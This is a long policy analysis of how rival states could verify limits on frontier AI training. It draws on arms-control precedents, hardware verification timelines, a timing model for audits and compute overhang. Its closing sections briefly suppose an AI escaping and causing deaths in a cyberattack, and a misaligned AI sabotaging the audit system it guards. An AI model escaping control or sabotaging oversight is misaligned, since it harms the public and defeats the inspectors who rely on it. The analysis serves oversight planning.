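*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 American–Soviet arms treaty, as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START had detailed inspection rules, a 15-year term, and a right to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests. New START shortened the notice to three months. Copying those terms in an AI agreement would be risky because six months is about as long as MIRI's estimate of the American lead. The other side might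 have only just rebuilt its training programme when the treaty ended.

The remaining option is a network of national institutes, in which each country inspects its own companies and the other countries review those inspections. International civil aviation uses a version of this system, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, sends experts from member states to review other members. Harack and colleagues expect the inspected state to prefer such indirect checks because they protect its secrets, and the other side to want direct access because it gives better information.

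| | New agency | US–China commission | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | International staff | Officials from the two countries | Each country's own regulator, with reviews by others |
| How soon it could start | Years after a deal | Months after a deal | Some work could start without a deal |
| Who judges an unclear case | A board of member states | Both governments, which may never agree | The regulator at home, at least at first |
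| Main weakness | More governments close to the secrets | Leaves out chipmaking states and other hosts | A rival has to trust the home regulator |

Neither the United States nor China has the kind of institute that a network would need. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that an executive order of June 2026 created only the beginnings of a voluntary process focused on cyber risks. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies share responsibility, and none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing its domestic rules.

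IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare for verification while national institutes develop technical capacity together. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practice and avoid an arms-control negotiation. They still want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 Geneva meeting that stalled.

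A commission looks like the best body to begin inspections, because it needs the fewest signatures and each side would do its own inspecting. The institutes could develop the tests it uses. An agency could take over later, when other countries have enough compute that an agreement between two countries no longer addresses the danger.

### How long earlier inspectorates took

The IAEA needed forty years to acquire its present powers:

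- In 1957, governments founded the agency.
- In 1961, it adopted its first inspection rules, which covered only small reactors.
- In 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and a year later the agency had a model agreement covering all nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons.
- In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting.
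- In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared work.

Politics caused most of the delay. The Soviet Union opposed the early safeguards and began to support them only in 1963. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets, so the 1971 model agreement limits routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. AI companies have the same fear today. The agency didn't get stronger powers to search for what states hadn't declared until 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had shown the need for them.

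The nuclear test ban took even longer. Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect explosions. In early 1963, the disagreement between the Americans and Soviets over a complete ban came down to how many inspections a year each side would allow on its territory (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Moscow offered two or three, and Washington wanted at least seven. That August they banned tests everywhere except underground, where inspections mattered most.

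Work on detection continued without a treaty. An international group of scientists began designing a global seismic network in 1976 and ran worldwide trials from 1984, so much of the design was ready when formal negotiations began in 1994. Countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Thirty years later, more than 300 of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories are certified, but the treaty isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't. Until they do, no country can demand an on-site inspection under it.

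Chemical weapons inspectors had a faster start. Governments had discussed a ban in Geneva since 1968, and the talks gained momentum after the Soviet Union accepted inspections on demand in 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. A preparatory commission then spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors while countries ratified, so inspections began within about two months of the treaty's entry into force in April 1997. In the United States, inspections of private companies, which also own most frontier data centres, took longer to begin. Congress passed the necessary law in October 1998, and inspectors didn't reach American chemical companies until 2000.

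The Joint Verification Experiment shows how quickly rivals can test a method once they want to. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to ratify it. In 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet test site within weeks of an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Official negotiations began in late 1987, and by September 1988 each government had measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with its own equipment. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

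Amodo cites this experiment as a model for AI, along with Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, and its first satellites were in orbit within days of the 1963 treaty's entry into force. In both cases engineers had working equipment before the final rules existed. The equivalent for AI would be an American team measuring a Chinese training run and a Chinese team measuring an American one, both on small clusters that held no developer's best model.

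### The critical path for AI

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence, so speeding up other steps doesn't make the project finish sooner. For an inspection body, the length of this path depends on which verification methods the agreement uses.

| What has to be ready | Estimated preparation | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
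| Inspectors who count chips and set up cameras | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Simple devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor and enclosure added to existing servers | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the spread of new chips | Scher and Thiergart |
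| Meters built into the chip to count its operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment | Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

Harack and colleagues also estimate that states could today verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, supply chips or pool resources for a common project, though the first two depend on the sender tolerating some risk of misuse. States could verify rules about what data centres compute only after serious work, for which Harack and colleagues allow up to five years. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then. These estimates assume that training across scattered sites works well and that algorithms improve quickly, so they are less optimistic than they appear.

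Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for building checks into hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. A cloud provider's billing records, for example, are usable now but would convince a rival of very little.

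**Research and red-teaming.** The estimate of several months for external devices covers designing, building and deploying them in a concentrated effort. Testing whether they survive attack takes longer. Lucid's test project covers 16 chips and is due to last 18 months. If the attackers find serious flaws, the engineers will need a second design and another round of attacks. A realistic schedule might allow 18 months for the first round, a year for the second, six months for manufacture and up to a year for installation, or about four years in total. Only the 18 months comes from a real project, but the total fits the "few years" that Harack and colleagues expect.

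Money shouldn't be the main constraint. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a plan for outside engineers to build a working FlexHEG, the secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, for between $10 million and $100 million. Even the upper figure is about a tenth of what 32,000 H100s cost. The engineers could run four mostly independent projects at the same time, then combine the results. They would still need help from chip designers or data-centre operators to install the processors at scale.

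**Chip design and manufacture.** Changes to the chip itself take longer because the steps are harder to overlap. Designers have to finish the circuit before a factory can make it, and a leading-edge wafer then spends three months or more in production. If engineers find a security flaw in the finished chip, they may have to wait for another batch. Someone also has to convince the rival government that the feature provides no hidden access, which means letting it inspect some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

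**Installation.** At eight chips per server, the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips would fill about 2.5 million servers. If a team could fit devices to ten servers a day, covering them all in a year would take about 1,000 teams. Ten teams could finish a site with 32,000 chips in eight weeks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests starting with the data centres that train the most powerful models, which would give much of the benefit with far fewer devices. However, a developer that wanted to cheat could train at a data centre without the devices.

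**Recruitment.** Placing two resident inspectors at each of the world's data centres above 10 megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart put at about 500, would take 1,000 people, plus analysts. Fewer might be needed because most data centres don't hold AI chips. Inspectors can be taught to count chips and check seals, but people who can find a hidden training run in a cluster's records are much scarcer, and AI companies want to hire them too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting on verifying AI development drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise describes the people building verification technology as a small group.

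**Negotiation.** Diplomats can negotiate while engineers develop the verification devices, but neither group can get far ahead of the other. Amodo says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some devices can check only one claim. Governments will hesitate to promise anything before they know what the devices can show. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may hold up an agreement before technical limits do.

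### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has to include a verified security feature. If installed capacity grows by a factor of g each year and nobody scraps an old chip, the share of capacity with the feature after t years is:

share = 1 − 1/g^t

If capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the requirement would make up 60% of it after one year, 84% after two and 90% after two and a half.

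| Yearly growth in capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 97% | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% | 5.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 31% | 52% | 12.6 years |

At 2.5-fold growth, designing and vetting the feature will likely account for most of the delay. Aarne and colleagues allow 18 months to four years for development, which brings the total time to reach 90% to between four and six and a half years. Their own total is five and a half to eight years because they allow four years for the feature to spread.

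A treaty could slow this process by limiting the production of new chips, as MIRI's draft might. Capacity would then grow more slowly, and the old chips would remain important for longer. A treaty that stopped production altogether would leave inspectors with only the chips that existed when it took effect.

A high share of new chips can be misleading, because the old chips would still exist. Even when the old chips made up only 10% of capacity, they would equal everything the world had when the requirement began. That stock would grow 39-fold from today's level during a four-year design phase. Inspectors would therefore have to scrap the old chips, watch them closely or fit them with external devices, however good the new ones were.

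Selling the feature before any treaty requires it could shorten the timeline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technology starts as commercial good practice and reaches most data centres in some countries before governments decide to use it for an agreement. The chips would already be in place, but a rival could not have watched their manufacture, so after signing, the parties would need to build more trust in the chips or begin work on replacements.

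### What a crisis or AI could speed up

The history of arms control may make the process look slower than it has to be, since many of the delays came from governments that didn't much want the result. Baker and colleagues point out that governments, even rival ones, have cooperated quickly when facing severe threats. The UN Security Council ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their partial test ban less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. After a serious AI accident, governments might skip years of argument over access and pay for several designs at once instead of waiting to see which works.

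AI could also do more of the engineering. It could draft circuit designs, write the software that analyses network traffic, and attack a device thousands of times before a human red team sees it. Suppose this made development k times faster. If D is the original development time in years and new chips still take 2.5 years to reach 90% of capacity, the total is:

total = D/k + 2.5

If development takes four years, doubling its speed cuts the total from 6.5 years to 4.5. A tenfold speedup cuts the total only to 2.9 years, because almost all the remaining time is spent replacing chips. External devices would benefit more from faster development, since they can be used without waiting for new chips.

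Neither a crisis nor better AI would much shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory. Technicians would still have to visit the servers, and inspectors would still need training and the host's permission to enter. Building trust could be the hardest step to speed up. A Chinese official has little reason to accept a device on the basis of an American AI's safety assessment, and a design that no human fully understands could take longer to vet. Attackers would have better AI too, so a device that passed last year's tests might need testing again.

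Governments in a hurry could instead choose a rule that needs less technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, argues in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Enforcing that rule needs none of the devices on the critical path, but the data centres would stay shut until engineers finished those devices.

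## How the value of audits depends on when advanced AI arrives

An inspection system that takes five years to build does little good if the danger arrives in two. Most supporters of audits think the danger comes from advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work of top human experts, including AI research. The case for building audits therefore depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive, which nobody knows.

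### Three dates that people run together

People who argue about whether it is too early for audits often have different dates in mind. They may mean the date when someone starts paying engineers and inspectors to build the system, the date when the system is reliable enough that rival governments would act on its findings, or the date when limits first require developers to hold back.

People can consistently want work on verification tools to start today and limits to take effect much later, or only if some warning sign appears. The AI company employees who signed July's open letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Scientists likewise began designing the seismic network for the nuclear test ban two decades before countries signed the treaty.

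Limits on training can also take effect before a reliable verification system exists. MIRI's draft treaty would impose its training cap while most of the measuring devices are still unfinished, and would keep chips switched off if inspectors can't check them.

Starting to build the system also has a much smaller downside than limiting training. The upper estimate for a working FlexHEG is $100 million, whereas a limit on training delays any benefits from AI. A government could reasonably start building on a modest suspicion of danger and wait for stronger evidence before it restricts anyone. That plan fails if the stronger evidence comes only when the danger does and the system isn't working yet.

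### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts changed a great deal in 2026. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks those AIs would then speed up research so much that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

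Patel's main evidence is progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and this autumn one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because a developer can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a theory of why. He also cites Anthropic's figures, according to which its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February.

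Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that pretraining loss is already a good measure, and that methods invented for one task often work on others, as with the transformer, which was designed for translation. The reply is stronger for pretraining than for reinforcement learning, since models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability.

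Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He discussed timing with Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-author of Plan A, in a conversation published by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave two estimates, which answer different questions:

- He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. In this scenario, AIs use a fixed pool of chips ever more efficiently to improve AI, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months.
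- His median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks it about as likely to come before that year as after it.

Quoting only the 2040 figure would make Erdil sound much less worried about the next two years than he is. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. He also thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, earlier than the late-2028 median he gave in July.

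Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a similarly early forecast. Speaking as a private citizen, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Evidence from inside the companies doesn't settle the matter. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI was automating some of the work but humans remained involved. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing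 capabilities.

Both statements could be true. AI can speed up coding and debugging without speeding up the whole process, if a slower step limits the overall pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. But it has reason to play down acceleration in a safety assessment, where faster progress would call for more precautions, and to play it up when promoting new products. Evaluators inside Google DeepMind could compare the two statements with internal records, as METR did at Anthropic.

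### A simple model of timing

The value of an audit system can be written as:

value = P × U × H

Here P is the chance that the system is ready before advanced AI arrives, U is the chance that states then use it, and H is the harm it would avoid if they did. Suppose advanced AI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, and the system takes L years to become reliable. If building starts now:

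P = (1 − h)^L

The early forecast in the table sets h at one third, which matches Christiano's estimate for the first year and gives a 70% chance of advanced AI by the end of 2029, roughly in line with Patel's view. The late forecast sets h at 5%, which puts the median at 2040, Erdil's date for full automation. The table also uses a U of 25% and an H of 100 points. All these numbers are illustrations, chosen to show how much the lead time matters.

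| Lead time | Ready in time (early forecast) | Value (early forecast) | Ready in time (late forecast) | Value (late forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 17 | 95% | 24 |
| 3 years | 30% | 7 | 86% | 21 |
| 5 years | 13% | 3 | 77% | 19 |

Lead time matters a great deal under the early forecast but little under the late one. Separately from the late forecast, Erdil estimates a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If that estimate is right, an audit system that takes three years to set up has at most an 80% chance of being ready in time, however distant full automation is.

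Waiting a year before starting multiplies the value by 1 − h, whatever the lead time, which is a loss of a third under the early forecast. A system with a three-year lead time would lose about 2.5 points under the early forecast and 1.1 under the late one. So although the system is worth less to someone who expects advanced AI soon, that person has more reason to start at once.

Systems that take longer usually catch more, which the table does not account for. Suppose a simple system takes one year and avoids 30 points of harm, while a full one takes five years and avoids 80. With U still at 25%, the simple system is worth 5.0 points under the early forecast and the full one 2.6. Under the late forecast, they are worth 7.1 and 15.5. The full system is worth more only if the yearly chance of advanced AI is below about 22%.

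A government can build both, but it should recognize that, if it gives the two forecasts equal weight, about 85% of the value of a five-year system comes from the possibility that the late forecast is right.

The three factors also affect each other. Scher and Thiergart argue that good verification can bring about an agreement, so finishing the system early may raise U. Evidence of danger would also raise U, but the most convincing evidence may come shortly before advanced AI, when there is little time to build the system.

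Early limits could also allow more time to build the verification system. If a rough slowdown cut the yearly chance of advanced AI arriving from one third to one sixth, a system that takes three years to build would have a 58% chance of being ready in time instead of 30%. This is the best reason to let some limits take effect before verification is reliable. But the slowdown would have to rely on weak checks, so it would work better with companies that want to cooperate than with governments that want to cheat.

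### Was it too early in 2023?

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

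This is a reasonable argument about when limits should take effect, but it doesn't apply to building the audit system. Engineers can design network taps, and governments can register chips, without a dangerous model to study. If a three-year programme to build and attack such a system had begun in 2023, when Shavit published his scheme for checking training runs, it could have finished by now.

Amodei also argues for slowing down because society needs time to decide how it wants to use AI, a reason that would have been just as good in 2023. He writes in his June essay that Anthropic and other safety advocates mostly backed measures at the time that would preserve options or allow a fast reaction later, such as disclosure laws and chip export controls. He says these felt like all that was possible then, but are not enough. That is close to favouring an early start and late limits, although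 the early start included little of the equipment that a treaty would need.

Some people still think it is too early for limits. Erdil opposes a pause for now, and according to a line quoted at the top of his conversation with Kokotajlo, people "still won't understand what's at stake" if developers pause today. In the model, this is a claim about U. A limit that arrives before the public sees the danger may lack the support to survive. That is a weak reason to delay building audit capacity, which needs little public support.

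### What gets harder with waiting

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several parts of a verification system need work long before anyone uses them. Chips are the clearest case, because inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory but have to search for one that has already been sold. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, starting a chip registry a year later would leave 2.5 times as much compute without a record from the factory.

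Waiting also makes small clusters more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about fifteenfold in two years. A system designed for a few hundred large data centres might have to cover thousands of smaller ones by the time it was ready.

They suggest some preparations that would commit governments to very little:

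- Governments could track the resale of advanced chips and require large compute providers to report where their AI data centres are.
- They could offer tax incentives to universities and start-ups that place small numbers of chips in large shared data centres.
- They could keep AI data centres out of sensitive military sites, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome.

The drawbacks of waiting are therefore a strong reason to start counting chips early. They are a weaker reason to limit training early, except for MIRI's point that a limit comes too late once someone has trained a dangerous model.

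### The risk of fixing the wrong measure

California's legal threshold for training compute is a good example for critics of early rules. The state set it at 10^26 operations in 2025, and a year later most of Anthropic's new models took less than that to train. Amodei had worried about this kind of mistake. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have added pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

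In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) says people worry too much about getting the rules exactly right. In Grace's view, regulating too much does far less harm than regulating too little, and badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident. Grace also doubts that a halt would become permanent, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

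This addresses the complaint that an early rule might be too strict, but not the complaint that it might restrict the wrong thing. If a treaty limited the number of operations used in training and a rival trained a dangerous model below that limit, the treaty would do harm because its parties would believe they were safe.

Governments can avoid much of this problem by settling the threshold late and building equipment that works with many rules. A chip registry and a secure room in which both sides can test a model are useful whether the agreement limits single runs, total research compute or capabilities. Chips built for one rule are riskier, because governments can vote to change a treaty's threshold but can't change millions of chips already installed. Scher and Thiergart hope for chips that can run models but can't practically train them. They warn that such chips would have to withstand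 future training methods, including ones that researchers develop specifically to get around the restriction.

### Does a pause end in a jump?

Another objection to a pause is that if chipmakers keep producing while developers may not train larger models, unused computing capacity grows, and developers can use all of it as soon as the pause ends. This is known as compute overhang. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover pointed out about a cap on pretraining loss.

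The table shows how much larger the biggest training run could be after a pause than before it if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column also assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and measures the run by the compute the old methods would have needed to match it.

| Length of pause | Chips accumulate, research stops | Chips and better methods accumulate |
|---|---|---|
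| 90 days | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 7.5 times |
| 2 years | 6.3 times | 56 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | about 24,000 times |

The 90-day wait that Amodei proposes and the six-week training delay that Lotz reported at Anthropic would cause almost no overhang, but a pause of several years would cause a lot. The figures are probably too high for a long pause, though, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, and researchers would struggle to develop better methods without large experiments.

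The jump also wouldn't take developers further than they would have gone without a pause, if progress otherwise followed the same path. A two-year pause followed by an instant jump still gives the world two extra years to prepare, but without the warning that a series of gradually stronger models would have given. Losing that warning could be serious if the pause ends just as AI becomes able to do AI research. In Erdil's account of an intelligence explosion, AIs work with a fixed pool of chips. A pool six times larger could run about six times as many AIs doing research.

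States could reduce the problem by ending a pause in steps. If they let the effective size of the largest run double every three months, they would work through a 56-fold overhang in about a year and a half. But they would need reliable audits throughout, because a developer that used its full capacity on the first day would gain a large lead. They would also need to know roughly how far algorithms had improved, which they can't learn by counting chips. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a long pause with poor verification, but much weaker against short delays or a slow release that inspectors can check.

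A pause on research would address the larger part of the overhang. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their model weights and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and slowing down would then be too risky for American companies, however badly their own models were behaving. He thinks slowing down during the explosion would have large downsides, so the companies should do it before.

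Christiano's argument works even if audits are years away, so it is a problem for anyone who wants late limits. Its weak point is the length of the pause. Scher and Thiergart cite research suggesting that security good enough to keep out the most capable governments could take many years to develop. It would also be very hard to confirm that a rival's researchers had stopped looking for better algorithms.

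### What could be ready within two years

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2028, governments will mostly have to rely on people with access.

Whistleblower channels and chip counts could start first because neither needs new technology. Embedded evaluators already work at Anthropic, as Amodei confirmed in November, and another company could admit them without waiting for a law. That matters because Leicht and Singer judged in September that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

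Evaluators inside American companies would give China little assurance. If the two governments wanted a limit that each could check within two years, they would probably have to combine chip counts with a crude rule, such as keeping some data centres switched off.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective method that might be ready in under two years. Inspectors would get temporary access to a data centre's code and record the pattern of power use and network traffic for each approved job. Afterwards they would watch only for patterns that didn't match. The inspected side would be revealing secrets to foreigners, so inspectors might have to live on site with restricted contact with home. Fast AI progress reduces this risk a little, because a secret that an inspector learns may be out of date within months.

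| Measure | If advanced AI arrives within two years | If it takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Useful, mainly at companies | Still useful, and staff have time to learn to trust them |
| Chip counts by inspectors | Useful if hosts consent | More useful, as most chips will have factory records |
| Embedded evaluators | Useful within a country | Could become part of mutual inspections |
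| Patterns of approved work | Possible, with access to code | Better, once red teams have tried to fool the monitors |
| Secure processors added to servers | Perhaps at a few large sites | Could cover most frontier training |
| Chips that can only run models | Too late | Possible, if anyone can make them resist new training methods |
| New chips with stronger security | Mostly too late | Could become the main source of evidence |

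Unfinished work in the lower half of the table could still be useful in a crisis. A prototype tested at ten sites would be a much better basis for a hurried agreement than a paper design.

### After advanced AI arrives

The timing model assumes, too pessimistically, that a system is worthless if advanced AI arrives before it is ready. If a late system instead keeps 30% of its value, a five-year system is worth about 10 points rather than 3 under the early forecast, but only 21 rather than 19 under the late forecast. For anyone who expects advanced AI soon, the case for funding slow projects therefore depends heavily on whether they would still work after it arrives.

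Auditors would still have plenty to check after advanced AI arrives, because its first developer would probably be ahead of the rest and an agreement could still cover later projects. Scher and Thiergart imagine one future in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless it can verify that the United States is not racing on to superintelligence. In another, an AI escapes and causes hundreds of deaths in a cyberattack, and frightened governments agree to restrict training. In both cases, demand for audits peaks when AI is already very capable.

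The audits would have to change, however. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would care more about who was running it than who was training the next one. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep the model's weights inside a few closely watched data centres. That works only if security is strong before the model exists, which is why they call it possibly the only chance to monitor inference. A chip registry would keep much of its value, because running millions of copies of a model takes a lot of hardware.

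The equipment would also face much stronger attackers. Security planners now prepare for operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. With advanced AI, a government's most important operations might be more comparable to 100,000 expert AIs working together, and less powerful groups could mount attacks that only a few states can manage today. Inspectors can update software quickly, but they can't quickly replace a seal or security chip in every server. A superintelligence might find a new way to make chips without using the factories under inspection. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design a system today that would survive superintelligence.

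AI could help the inspectors too. An AI that both sides trusted could read a rival's code and data, answer one agreed question, and reveal nothing else. Developers could also train models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the AI systems of 2024, but that it might be as hard as alignment for much more capable ones. Both ideas depend on models doing what their makers intend, and a misaligned AI guarding the audit system might sabotage it.
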